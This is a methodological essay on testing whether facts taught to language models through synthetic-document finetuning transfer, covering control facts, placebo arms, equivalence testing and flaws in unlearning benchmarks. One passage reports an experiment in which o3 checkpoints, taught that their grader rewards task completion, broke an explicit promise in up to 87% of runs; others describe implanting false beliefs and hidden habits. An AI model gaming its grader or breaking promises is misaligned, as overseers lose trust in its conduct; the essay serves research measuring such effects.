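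**The number of facts** taught to a model matters, since the twenty-fact experiment showed that teaching many in sequence hurts its use of the earlier ones. That cannot explain the failures in the Consortium and Llama experiments, where each model learned a single claim. The number of claims in a study also matters, because results vary widely between claims. A study of one or three can easily include only claims that are hard for a model to use, or only easy ones. The 24 claims of Slocum and colleagues and the 25 of Sutradhar and Roger are a better guide to what usually happens.

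How far a test is from the taught fact explains the results more than any other factor. The Consortium model scored high on one set of questions but behaved almost normally in workplace scenarios. The fact, the training text and the weights were the same in both, so the difference must lie in the tests. The high-scoring questions often contained the phrase "long-horizon", and the workplace scenarios were not built around it.

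Other tests of generality contain similar hints. The trading task from Slocum and colleagues includes the remark that human traders seem to cluster their orders around certain price levels, which is already most of the false claim. Sutradhar and Roger used the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. One of their Fermi estimates is the height of Canada's capital above sea level, which is hardly further from the taught fact than a recall question. Estimating the bakery's maintenance budget takes several more steps, but it is also classed as a Fermi estimate. Readers therefore need to see the questions, because a label such as "practical task" or "Fermi estimate" reveals little about how far a question is from the taught fact.

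However, a taught fact can bear directly on a model's decision even when the task is worded very differently from the training documents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applied synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during its training. One set of documents said that the automated grader scoring the model rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A contrasting set reversed the two preferences. The models then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A version from late in training broke the promise in 87% of runs after the first set of documents and in 9% after the contrasting set. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%.

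So a fact from documents can strongly affect what a model does if the model already considers that kind of information when it decides. The early version had access to the same documents but responded much less, which suggests that a fact can also have a weak effect on behaviour because the model knows it but gives it little weight.

These experiments also show why it helps to compare two opposite claims. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than before training, perhaps because honesty came up so often in both. Comparing it with the base model alone would have mixed this effect with the effect of the claim.

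The documents about factory farming did not affect practical tasks, and those about the Consortium had little effect on the workplace scenarios. The SDF recipe itself may be one reason. Its masked tag and ordinary web pages discourage a model from bringing up the fact where nobody wants it, and they might also discourage the model from using the fact where it would be useful. Slocum and colleagues found that these measures lowered their scores only slightly. But a score that leaves out ambiguous answers could miss this problem, because a program in which the fact never appears is not counted. The web pages cannot explain the Consortium result, because that experiment used none.

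## Does a gain over the base model show that the fact itself spread?

Training can change a model's behaviour for reasons other than the taught fact. For example, teaching an early version of o3 either of two opposite claims about a grader made it break its promise less often. Suppose a model answers 25% of multiple-choice questions about invented facts correctly before training and 45% afterwards, and the difference is statistically significant. This is evidence that the training raised the score, though whether another run would do the same depends on how much scores vary between seeds. It doesn't show which part of the training raised the score.

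Other causes of a gain are more plausible for some tests than for others. Jang and colleagues' model gave 97.7% of the invented capitals in a list entry, and it could hardly have done that without learning which capital belongs to which country. But a model can gain many points on a multiple-choice test by getting better at ruling out wrong options.

### Better scores on facts nobody taught

Kirchenbauer and colleagues looked for such effects with FictionalQA, their dataset about 100 invented events. They fine-tuned models from the Llama and Gemma families, starting with 50 steps on web text alone. After that, 5% of the texts in each batch, or about six out of 128, were invented documents. They divided the documents between training and testing in several ways:

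- **By event.** They trained on two-thirds of the events and withheld every document about the rest.
- **By document.** They trained on all the events but withheld one document in each of the five styles for every event.
- **By style.** They withheld all the news articles, or all the blog posts, and trained on the other four styles.

They also trained on the fact sheets behind the documents, again withholding a third of the events.

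The split by event is the most useful here because questions about the withheld events serve as control facts. The table gives the multiple-choice results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Questions | Correct before training | Correct after training | Gain over base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,984 about events in training | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| 1,052 about withheld events | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

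If we treat the questions as independent, the gain on the trained events is about 13 standard errors above zero. But the model improved almost as much on events it had never read about. The difference between the two gains, which is the part specific to the trained facts, is about half a point, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2.9 to 3.9 points. The real uncertainty is larger, because several questions are about the same event and the figures come from one training run. The model may have learned a few facts that helped it on this test, or it may have learned none that did.

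The invented documents probably caused the improvement, since the placebo arm, which trained on web text, showed no improvement. However, that arm used Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model than the one in the table.

Before reading any of the documents, the larger models already beat the 25% expected from guessing, so chance is the wrong baseline. The final 45.3% is 20 points above chance but 13 points above the score before training. Adding more options did not solve the problem. With ten options, where guessing gives 10%, even the weakest model started at around 15%.

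Results from the other splits suggest that the facts themselves may have mattered somewhat. Accuracy rose more when the training documents covered all the events than when they covered two-thirds of them. It rose least after training on the fact sheets, although the model had almost memorised those. This is weak evidence, though, because the splits also differ in the number and variety of documents.

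### Other ways to gain points

Some of the improvement in FictionalQA came from rejecting one common bad option, "Western and Eastern". Llama-3.1-8B corrected its answers to 357 questions about trained events, and it had originally chosen that option on 93 of them. It also corrected its answers to 183 questions about withheld events, including 54 where it had originally chosen that option. To drop that option, the model only had to learn what sort of answer such questions need.

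A model can also learn which answers are common. In *Writability and the Pathway*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) attached trainable memory tables to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They taught it 50 invented facts of seven kinds, each as a single statement such as "Altherion was founded in the year 1380", and held back another 50 as controls. After training, the model completed all the taught statements correctly. It also completed up to 29% of the controls correctly, compared with none before training.

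Shared answers are enough to explain this. For 35 of the 50 control facts, the answer was also the answer to some taught fact. A program that ignored the name in each statement and gave the most common taught answer of the right kind would correctly complete 26% of the control statements. The model often did something similar. At least 68% of its completions of the control statements contained the answer to a different taught fact of the same kind.

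**The form of the answer** can affect the score as much as its content. When Gao and colleagues gave the unmodified GPT-2 the right fact in its prompt and asked about it, 49 of 50 replies contained the expected answer, but only two contained nothing else. Under strict scoring, "In 1380." was wrong because the expected answer was "1380". Training that made the replies shorter could raise a strict score a lot without teaching any facts. Strict scoring can also hide learning. All the trained versions scored zero on ordinary questions, even though they correctly answered that "Yewdale specializes in the production of fine porcelain".

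A model may also score high because it has learned to give one answer to one kind of prompt. In one experiment, *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models on 800 false examples per target fact, applying the training only to the words of the answer. The models then gave the false answers to all 55 test prompts, including 11 that stated the truth. But the larger model, with 1.5 billion weights, still gave the true answer to 10 of 11 reversed questions and rejected all 11 false statements when asked whether they were correct. Its gain over the base model on the 55 prompts would be large, but would be weak evidence of how it answers other kinds of prompts.

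Training may also make a model more willing to agree with any claim about an invented thing. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a check for this. If a model has been taught that a drug called Hoibalbali cures the invented disease Blue Striped Axzazari, the paper also asks it whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. A model that agrees with both claims has not learned what the drug cures. The paper also asks the model both whether an answer is correct and whether it is incorrect, so that a model cannot pass by always saying yes.

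Scoring rules can also produce a gain, for example by leaving out ambiguous answers, as in the practical tasks of Slocum and colleagues. In those tasks, high baselines for plausible claims also made the final scores look more impressive than the gains.

### When invented things start to seem real

Nutter and colleagues measured a more general change after SDF. They trained models on documents about PRISM-4, an AI system with a hidden habit, such as promoting itself or bringing up animal welfare. In the documents, an invented company called Nexus Research made the system. They then tested whether the models could still tell real things from unreal ones when these were unrelated to the documents.

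Their test used 50 real entities, such as Princess Diana, 49 well-known fictional ones, and 47 names they had made up, such as Orrenhaus Labs. For each one, they gave the model an unfinished answer like "Is Harry Potter real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional". They averaged the results over seven wordings and several system prompts. The separation is

separation = average probability of "real" for real entities − average for unreal entities.

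They call a loss of separation between real and made-up entities *reality drift*. In Qwen3-14B, that separation fell from 87 to 31 points, averaged over the four habits. After training, the model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. The chance it gave the made-up entities rose from about 6% to 59%.

The figure for Harry Potter is probably higher than the share of replies in which the model would call him real. The test compares only two possible continuations, and in most wordings their combined probability was typically below 5%. Nutter and colleagues also let the models write their replies and had a judge sort them. The trained models treated well-known fictional entities as real in about 30% of the sorted replies, compared with 53% in the original test on the same entities. For made-up names, the two methods gave similar figures, 58% and 60%.

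Drift was smaller when the documents taught ordinary false facts. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on five such claims, one at a time. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The average chance the model gave made-up entities rose from 6% to 19%. Half of the training examples were ordinary web text or chats, which may have limited the drift.

Even modest reality drift can distort a test of transfer. A base model may decline to answer questions about a company absent from its training data, while a model with reality drift may treat the company as real and guess. Some of its guesses will be right, and a comparison with the base model would count them as gains. Testing control facts about other invented companies would reveal the effect.

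### Moving the add-on and tagging the documents

Nutter and colleagues suspect that SDF causes drift by interfering with what the model learned when it became an assistant. Their remedy, which they call *grafting*, trains the add-on on an earlier version of the model:

1. They take the pretrained checkpoint, which is the model as it was before its training as an assistant.
2. They train a LoRA add-on on the synthetic documents, using this checkpoint.
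3. They add the resulting change in the weights to the finished assistant.

If ΔW is the change learned from the documents, the new weights are

W_assistant + ΔW = W_pretrained + ΔW + (W_assistant − W_pretrained).

This might work because the right-hand side approximates training on the documents before the assistant training. It starts from the pretrained weights, adds the change from training on the documents, and then adds the change that assistant training had already made, so the assistant training doesn't have to be repeated. The result is only approximate, since the assistant training might have gone differently after the documents.

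With grafting, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 25% chance of being real and the made-up names 23% on average. It still gave PRISM-4 about 98%, slightly more than after ordinary SDF. But the trained habits were somewhat weaker in Qwen3-14B and much weaker in Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 43 out of 100 for showing them, compared with 75 after ordinary SDF.

For the five false facts, the separation was 81 points after grafting and 67 after ordinary SDF, but the grafted model expressed the false beliefs less often (82% against 93%). To check whether weaker belief explained the smaller drift, Nutter and colleagues tested earlier checkpoints from ordinary SDF, where belief was about as strong as with grafting. The separation there was only 60 points, so weaker belief does not seem to be the reason.

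Document tags also reduce drift. Putting a masked tag in front of every document lowered the average chance that models gave made-up names from 59% to 28% after ordinary SDF and from 23% to 10% after grafting. But the tagged models also showed the trained habits less, by about 13 points after ordinary SDF and 10 after grafting. Applying the ordinary add-on at one and a half times its trained strength more than made up for this on average, but it raised the chance of made-up names to about 70%, above the 59% without tags.

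Dropping answers also affects comparisons of drift. When Nutter and colleagues sorted written replies from Llama 3.3 70B about made-up names, they dropped those that the judge marked "unknown", which left 32% of replies after ordinary SDF and 71% after grafting. In the remaining replies, ordinary SDF models treated made-up names as real 60 percentage points more often than grafted models did. The difference falls to 44 points if each "unknown" counts as a denial and to 25 if it counts as half a yes. Grafting does better under all three rules, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on which rule is used.

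### Deriving the fact-specific gain

Neither remedy removes the general effects of training completely, so experimenters still have to measure them. Let F be the average gain that comes from having the tested fact in the training text, and let G be the gain from everything else about the training. For the two sets of facts,

gain on taught facts = F + G_taught,

gain on control facts = G_control.

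Subtracting the second line from the first gives

fact-specific gain = F + (G_taught − G_control).

If the general effects are the same for both sets, the bracket is zero and the fact-specific gain equals F.

Take an invented example. The score on taught facts rises from 25% to 45%, and the score on control facts rises from 25% to 38%:

(45 − 25) − (38 − 25) = 20 − 13 = 7 points.

Only 7 of the 20 points are specific to the taught facts. The model would probably have gained the other 13 from similar training on different facts.

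Economists use the same calculation, called difference-in-differences, to estimate the effects of policies. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* to estimate how much better a model predicts a passage because it trained on that passage. The model also gets better at predicting text in general, so they subtracted the improvement on passages held out of training from the improvement on passages in the training data.

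Their estimate rests on two assumptions. *Parallel trends* means that if the model had not been trained on the taught passages, its performance on them would have changed by as much as its performance on the held-out ones (G_taught = G_control). *No anticipation* means that training on a passage has no effect before it happens, which here requires that the base model has not already seen the taught facts.

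A simpler method compares the two sets only after training. In the example this also gives 7 points, because both sets started at 25%. But the method works only if the two sets were equally easy before training. Parallel trends is a weaker requirement, because the sets may start at different levels as long as the general effects would change their scores by the same amount. In FictionalQA, the scores on trained and withheld events differed by 1.9 points after training, but 1.4 points of that difference existed before training.

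### Where the subtraction can go wrong

**Familiar answers** can make the fact-specific gain too large. The answers to taught facts appear in the training text, and a model may learn to prefer them without connecting them to the right questions. This raises G_taught more than G_control, even if the taught facts were chosen at random. In Gao and colleagues' data, always giving the most common taught answer of the right kind would be correct for 38% of the taught facts and 26% of the control facts, so a model could gain 12 points without learning anything about any individual name. In a multiple-choice test, experimenters can reduce the problem by taking the wrong options from the answers to other taught facts, so every option is familiar.

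Overlap between the taught and control facts usually has the opposite effect. If some control facts share answers with taught facts, or follow from them, the teaching raises the control score too. Subtracting that score then removes some of what the model learned from the measured gain. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450 °F might reasonably raise its estimate for muffins, so a question about muffins would be a good test of transfer but a poor control.

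Kirchenbauer and colleagues suspected that their invented events had more in common than they intended. They compared the names and words in the documents and answers, looking for extra overlap between the trained and withheld questions that the model answered correctly only after training. They found none, so shared words alone do not explain the improvement on withheld events.

A fact-specific gain can look smaller than it is when scores approach their maximum. After ordinary SDF, the average probability that Nutter and colleagues' model assigned to PRISM-4 being real rose from 25% to 95%, while the average for made-up names rose from about 6% to 59%. The difference between these gains is about 17 points, compared with about 55 points after grafting. But PRISM-4 could not have risen by more than 75 points in either case, while the made-up names had much more room. The 17 points therefore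 probably understate the effect of training on text about PRISM-4.

The same problem appears well below 100%, because general effects can only help with questions that the model would otherwise get wrong. Suppose that in the invented example the model always answers correctly when it knows a taught fact, and otherwise does as well as on the control facts. If it knows a share k of the taught facts, then

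45 = 100k + 38(1 − k),

so k = 7/62, or about 11%. A fact-specific gain of 7 points can thus mean that the model has learned about one fact in nine.

Scores of zero are just as misleading. Under strict scoring, Gao and colleagues' models scored zero on questions about both taught and control facts, so the fact-specific gain was also zero. When the researchers instead counted every reply that contained the right answer, the best version rose from zero to 28.7% on taught facts and from zero to 7.3% on control facts. That is a fact-specific gain of 21.4 points, though common answers may account for some of it.

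### What placebo training adds

Control facts show how much of a gain is general, and placebo training helps to identify the cause of a gain or a loss. For example, after training on the FictionalQA documents, the models became slightly worse at predicting the answers to real trivia questions, but training on web text alone had a similar effect, so the documents probably didn't cause the decline.

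A placebo arm is especially useful when the measured effect is small. In an early test in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, a model trained on false claims about real capitals gave the false answers 8.3% of the time, compared with 4.4% after training on clean text. So more than half of the false answers might have occurred without the false claims.

Placebo training can also correct the baseline when the trained model differs from the original in other ways. In one experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen3-14B on their documents and then trained it as an assistant themselves. The resulting model gave PRISM-4 about a 95% chance of being real, compared with 25% for the official Qwen3-14B assistant. Their placebo model, trained on web text of the same length instead of the documents and then given the same assistant training, gave 53%, even though that text didn't mention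 PRISM-4. The gain is about 42 points over the placebo, compared with 70 over the official assistant.

If the placebo text consists of documents about other invented facts, the experimenter can ask both models the same questions and subtract the placebo model's score from the trained model's. The taught and control questions then don't need to be equally hard, but the difference in scores also includes random variation between the two training runs.

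When the taught and control facts swap roles in a second run, each model serves as the other's placebo. If model A learned set A and model B learned set B, the fact-specific gain is the average of two differences:

½ [(model A on set A − model B on set A) + (model B on set B − model A on set B)].

This removes differences in difficulty between the sets, along with any advantage from one run producing a better model overall. It does not remove the preference for familiar answers, because each model has read the answers to only its own set.

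## If no transfer is detected, has transfer been ruled out?

A fact-specific gain can also be too small to tell apart from zero. Suppose an experimenter teaches a model invented facts in English, asks about them in Korean, and repeats the experiment with three seeds. The fact-specific gains in Korean are 1, 4 and 7 percentage points, with a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 3 and a standard error of 3/√3, or 1.73. The mean is 2.3 standard errors above zero, which for three runs gives a p-value of about 0.15. This result doesn't rule out transfer to Korean, though the experimenter might report that the facts did not transfer.

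The results don't rule out transfer. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −3.5 to 11.5 points, so the results are consistent with a true gain of zero, but also with one of 10 points. The best single estimate is 4 points, and all three runs showed a gain.

### Two ways to misread a null result

A p-value above 0.05 means that results like these would not be very surprising if the true gain were zero, but they might be no more surprising if it were 4 or 8 points. The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland warned in a 1995 article, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, against treating such a result as evidence of no effect. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, still count this mistake among the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. They point out that a non-significant result can occur either because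 there is no meaningful difference or because the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect one.

Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect is a common mistake, even among researchers who are trained in statistics. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them drew that conclusion from a non-significant test. The mistake can also affect policy. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* criticises a study of wild salmon that rejected three hypotheses about how fighting a virus might harm the fish because its results were not significant. Whether the virus threatens wild salmon is disputed.

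The other misreading is to conclude that two effects differ because one is statistically significant and the other is not. Suppose a model gains 6 points on paraphrased questions and 3 points on application questions, each with a standard error of 2 points. With many seeds, the first gain has a p-value of about 0.003 and the second about 0.13. The difference between the gains is 3 points. If the two errors are independent, its standard error is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, and its p-value is about 0.29. These results are therefore weak evidence that the fact spreads to paraphrases but not to applications. Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern described this problem in their 2006 article *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

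This mistake is easy to make in experiments on transfer because they test a series of contexts and look for the point where the gain disappears. The gain may stop being significant on the Korean questions only because there are fewer of them. To claim that transfer is weaker in Korean, the experimenter has to test the difference between the two gains. If the same trained models answered both sets of questions, subtracting one gain from the other within each seed is best, because it removes whatever made a particular run good or bad on both sets.

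### Reversing the null hypothesis

An experiment can show that a gain is smaller than some size that matters, but not that it is exactly zero, because a gain too small to detect is always possible. The experimenter fixes that size in advance as a margin m, and takes as the null hypothesis that the true gain Δ is at least m or at most −m. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the experimenter concludes that Δ is between −m and m.

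The usual method is the *two one-sided tests* procedure, or TOST, which Donald Schuirmann described in 1987. It comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Lakens later adapted it for psychologists. With a mean gain M over n seeds, a standard deviation s and a standard error SE = s/√n, the two test statistics are

t_lower = (M + m) / SE,

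t_upper = (M − m) / SE.

The first tests whether the true gain could be −m or lower, and the second whether it could be m or higher. Let t\* be the value that a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds 5% of the time. It is 2.92 for three seeds, 1.83 for ten and 1.68 for forty. The experimenter can claim equivalence if t_lower is above t\* and t_upper is below −t\*. The overall p-value is the larger of the two one-sided p-values.

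The risk of a false claim stays at or below 5% even with two tests. If the true gain is m or more, the experimenter makes a false claim only if the upper test wrongly rejects, which happens at most 5% of the time. The same holds for the lower test if the true gain is −m or less. The gain cannot be in both ranges, so the two risks do not add together.

There is a simpler way to carry out the procedure, which is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, prove this for a comparison of two training methods. For a single set of gains, the proof takes two lines of rearrangement:

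t_lower > t\* ⇔ M + m > t\*·SE ⇔ M − t\*·SE > −m,

t_upper < −t\* ⇔ M − m < −t\*·SE ⇔ M + t\*·SE < m.

The 90% interval runs from M − t\*·SE to M + t\*·SE, because t\* leaves 5% of the distribution on each side. So both tests reject exactly when the lower end is above −m and the upper end is below m. A 95% interval between −m and m also guarantees that both tests reject, but it is a stricter requirement. Knopov and Shvai recommend always reporting the interval with the margin, because readers who prefer a different margin can then check the result against their own.

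Some claims concern only one direction. Sutradhar and Roger wanted their model to follow a false fact when the fact was in the prompt and to ignore it otherwise. Saying that such a fact barely leaks out of its context means only that the gain elsewhere is below m. The null hypothesis is then Δ ≥ m, and the upper test is enough. Equivalently, only the upper end of the 90% interval has to be below m.

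The one-sided and two-sided tests can give different results. For example, gains of −12, −9 and −6 points have a 90% interval from −14.1 to −3.9. With a margin of 5 points, they pass the one-sided test because leakage of 5 points or more is very unlikely, but they fail the two-sided test because the training may well have lowered the score by more than 5 points.

### Detected, bounded, both or neither

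Suppose the experimenter with the Korean questions had fixed a margin of 5 points. For the three gains of 1, 4 and 7, t_lower is 9/1.73 = 5.2, which is above the required 2.92. But t_upper is −1/1.73 = −0.58, well above the required −2.92. The table adds three other invented experiments. Two have the same mean and standard deviation but more seeds, and the last has three seeds with gains close to zero.

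| Fact-specific gains | 90% interval | p-value for "no gain" | p-value for "5 points or more" (TOST) | Transfer detected? | Bounded within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seeds: 1, 4, 7 | −1.1 to 9.1 | 0.15 | 0.31 | no | no |
| 10 seeds, mean 4 | 2.3 to 5.7 | 0.002 | 0.16 | yes | no |
| 40 seeds, mean 4 | 3.2 to 4.8 | below 0.001 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 seeds: −1, 0, 1 | −1.7 to 1.7 | 1.00 | 0.007 | no | yes |

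Only the last row supports a claim that there was no transfer large enough to matter. In the first row, the experimenter has learned very little and should say so. With ten seeds, there is transfer, but it may or may not be large enough to matter. With forty, there is some transfer, but it is smaller than 5 points, which is too small to matter.

A failed equivalence test is as easy to misread as a failed test for a difference. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models that had gone through unlearning still wrote like the original models on text they were not supposed to forget. The scores ran from 0 to 1, and the equivalence margin was 0.1. All the TOST p-values were above 0.05, and the paper reports that equivalence is "therefore rejected". But these tests could only reject non-equivalence, and they failed to do so. For Dutch narrative voice,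 the score fell only from 1.0 to 0.979, so that comparison was undecided. For the plots of English texts, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.79, with a TOST p-value of about 0.94. A test of whether that drop was larger than 0.1 would therefore have had a p-value of about 0.06. A real loss is likely in that case, but the result narrowly misses the usual threshold.

Some experiments have almost no chance of showing that two methods are equivalent, even when they are. Knopov and Shvai reanalysed a comparison of two training methods with two runs each. The methods differed by less than 0.006 in AUROC, which measures how well a model separates two groups (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). That difference was within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the TOST p-value was 0.33, too high to show equivalence. In simulations with the same scatter between runs, two runs per method showed equivalence only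 about 3% of the time.

### Earlier facts and later facts

O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts in sequence and found that it remembered the earlier ones much better if every fact came with varied examples. The varied examples might have fixed each fact more firmly when the model learned it, or made the later training less destructive. To separate these explanations, they taught a model one original fact and then ten later facts, always the same ten in the same order. They wrote the original fact either as a repeated statement or as varied examples, and chose between the same two formats independently for the later facts. They did this for 24 original facts, with three seeds each.

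The table shows how often the models still answered questions about the original fact correctly at the end.

| | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original fact as a repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Original fact as varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Switching the later facts to varied examples raised the score by 37.6 points on average, with a 95% interval from 28.9 to 46.3. Doing the same for the original fact changed the score by −2.4 points, with an interval from −9.2 to 4.1.

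The second interval includes zero, so O'Neill and colleagues did not detect an effect of how they wrote the original fact. The interval lies inside ±10 points, so it excludes effects that large, but it does not lie inside ±5 points, because the varied examples might have lowered retention by as much as 9 points. This is a 95% interval. An equivalence test would use the 90% interval, which would be slightly narrower, from about −8 to 3, but would lead to the same conclusion for both margins.

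The answer is clearer for the one-sided question of whether a fact lasts longer when the model learns it from varied examples. The interval excludes a benefit of 5 points or more, but a smaller benefit remains possible. Some benefit is plausible because the model can use such a fact more flexibly from the start.

The experiment also supports the claim that the later facts matter more than the original fact. The upper end of the interval for the original fact's effect is 9.2 points, well below the lower end of the interval for the later facts' effect, 28.9 points. This comparison uses the sizes of the two effects, so it avoids the mistake that Gelman and Stern described.

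O'Neill and colleagues' estimate of the *interaction* is too imprecise to support their claim that it is negligible. The interaction is how much the effect of the original fact's format depends on the format of the later facts. Its interval runs from −11.5 to 14.1 points. An interaction of 10 points is within that interval and would be more than a quarter of the main effect they found.

The −2.4 points, an average over both columns, may also understate the effect of the original fact's format. When the later facts were repeated statements, the models had forgotten almost everything, so the format had little room to make a difference. The intervals come from resampling the 24 original facts, so they don't account for how the result might change with a different set of ten later facts.

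### An update that avoids earlier updates

Even with varied examples, the models answered fewer than half of the questions about earlier facts correctly. One possible cause is that each new LoRA add-on disturbs the previous ones. LoRA's matrix A determines which directions in the model's hidden state an add-on responds to. If two add-ons respond to the same directions, the newer one may interfere with the older one. O'Neill and colleagues tried a method called O-LoRA, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

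loss = ordinary loss + λ Σ ‖A_old A_newᵀ‖².

The sum runs over all earlier add-ons, and each term is zero if the new add-on responds only to directions perpendicular to those the earlier add-on responds to. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the comparison runs used λ = 0.

After twenty facts, accuracy on application and composition questions about the earlier facts was 46.7% with the O-LoRA penalty and 44.4% without it, over three pairs of runs. O'Neill and colleagues correctly write in the text that O-LoRA "did not establish" higher accuracy. In their figure caption, they make the stronger claim that it "does not improve" retention.

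The observed difference is 2.3 points in favour of O-LoRA, reported without an interval. With three pairs, a 90% interval extends 1.69 times the standard deviation of the paired differences to each side. If that standard deviation were 3 points, the interval would run from −2.8 to 7.4. The standard deviation would have to be below 1.6 points to exclude a benefit of 5 points. Without the individual differences, readers can't tell whether the experiment set a useful upper limit on the benefit.

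O-LoRA should also have little effect here, even if interference between overlapping add-ons can be harmful, because the add-ons barely overlapped to begin with. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical directions), the penalty lowered the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029. A null result would therefore be weak evidence about models whose add-ons overlap a lot.

### When a high p-value counts as success

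The most consequential misuse of a null result in work on fictional facts is probably in TOFU, the dataset of fictitious authors. Maini and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that had unlearned some authors behaved like a *retain model*, which they had fine-tuned on the other authors only. For each question about a forgotten author, they calculated the truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a paraphrased right answer,

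with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. If the question is which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, a model that remembers finds "historical fiction" much more probable than "romance", so its ratio is low.

They then compared the truth ratios of the two models with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The null hypothesis is that both models' ratios come from the same distribution. For each possible cut-off, the test compares the share of questions whose ratio lies below it in each model. The test statistic D is the largest difference between these shares. Maini and colleagues call the p-value the *forget quality* and treat a high value as strong forgetting. They describe it as a measure of confidence that the two distributions are the same.

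A p-value does not measure that. It also depends heavily on the number of questions N, as a formula in *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) makes clear:

forget quality ≈ 2 exp(−N·D²).

TOFU's forget sets contain 2, 10 and 20 authors, with 20 questions per author. The table shows this formula's result for each set.

| Questions in the forget set | Forget quality when D = 0.2 | Largest D that still passes at 0.05 |
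|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

The same gap between the models counts as a clear success on the smallest question set and a severe failure on the largest, so a researcher would get the best score by using as few questions as possible.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) notes that forget quality measures "detectability rather than magnitude". Its method scored 0.77 on the smallest forget set with one model and 0.92 with another. With 40 questions, those values correspond to gaps of 0.150 and 0.125, or six questions and five, so a single question accounts for the difference between the scores. With 200 questions, a gap of 0.150 would give a forget quality of about 0.02 and fail the test.

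The problem does not undermine Maini and colleagues' main conclusion, that the four unlearning methods they tried worked poorly. That conclusion rests mostly on low p-values, which do show a difference, and on the damage that unlearning did to the models' other abilities. They also warn that a model producing gibberish can get a high forget quality because it assigns equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, so they report forget quality together with a measure of the model's general usefulness. The misreading matters more for later methods that pass the test.

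Some critics have attacked other parts of the measure. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) describes a model whose forget quality, on a logarithmic scale, rose from −20.73 to −5.03 after unlearning. This was still a fail, but it looked like great progress, even though the model continued to reproduce the answers it was supposed to forget. The score dropped to −31.05 when it was calculated from the original answers instead of paraphrases.

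Later benchmarks have dealt with the p-value in different ways:

- *CLEAR* (2024), which adds faces to the fictitious authors, replaces the p-value with a distance between the two distributions and subtracts it from 1. This measures the size of the gap, but a reader still needs to know what counts as close. The retain model scores 1.00 by definition, and the model before any unlearning already scores 0.85. No unlearning method in the main comparison scores higher than that.
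- *DP2Unlearning* (2025) keeps the rule that a p-value of at least 0.05 indicates good forgetting. It justifies the threshold by the size of the dataset, 4,000 questions, although TOFU's forget sets contain at most 400.
- *SALMUBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that link images and text, calls a non-significant result the ideal outcome of all its tests. It takes such a result to show that unlearning has "perfectly reached its target state".
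- *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) points out that an unlearned model can differ detectably from a retrained one and still have forgotten what it should. Its alternative test checks whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model than to the original. But the null hypothesis is still that unlearning worked, so a test with too little data will again tend to favour success.

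An equivalence test would put the burden of proof on whoever claims that unlearning succeeded. The experimenter would set a margin, the largest acceptable distance from the retain model, and a method would pass only if the upper end of the 90% interval for its distance were below that margin. Using more questions would then make it easier for a good method to pass. The experimenter could base the margin on how much retain models differ from each other when only the seed changes, since no unlearning method should have to do better than that.

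*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) uses TOST in this way on image classifiers. It says unlearning researchers usually judge two methods to be similar by looking at the numbers.

### Who sets the margin, and on what grounds?

Anyone who claims that an effect is small has to state what "small" means, and readers can then disagree. This rarely happens. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model, which stores its weights with less precision, performs as well as the original. None came with a margin declared in advance, meaning the largest difference in performance that would still count as small.

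The best basis for choosing a margin is how the result will be used. A company that teaches its model internal documents in English might decide that a gain of less than 5 points in Korean is too small to be worth offering to Korean customers. A safety researcher who needs a false fact to stay in one context might accept at most 1 point of leakage.

The margin should also depend on how much the model learned in the training context. If its score there rose by 91 points, a transfer effect within a 5-point margin is less than about one-eighteenth of that gain. If the score rose by only 10 points, an effect within the same margin could be nearly half of the gain, and calling that "no meaningful transfer" would be misleading. Stating the margin as a share of the gain may be clearer.

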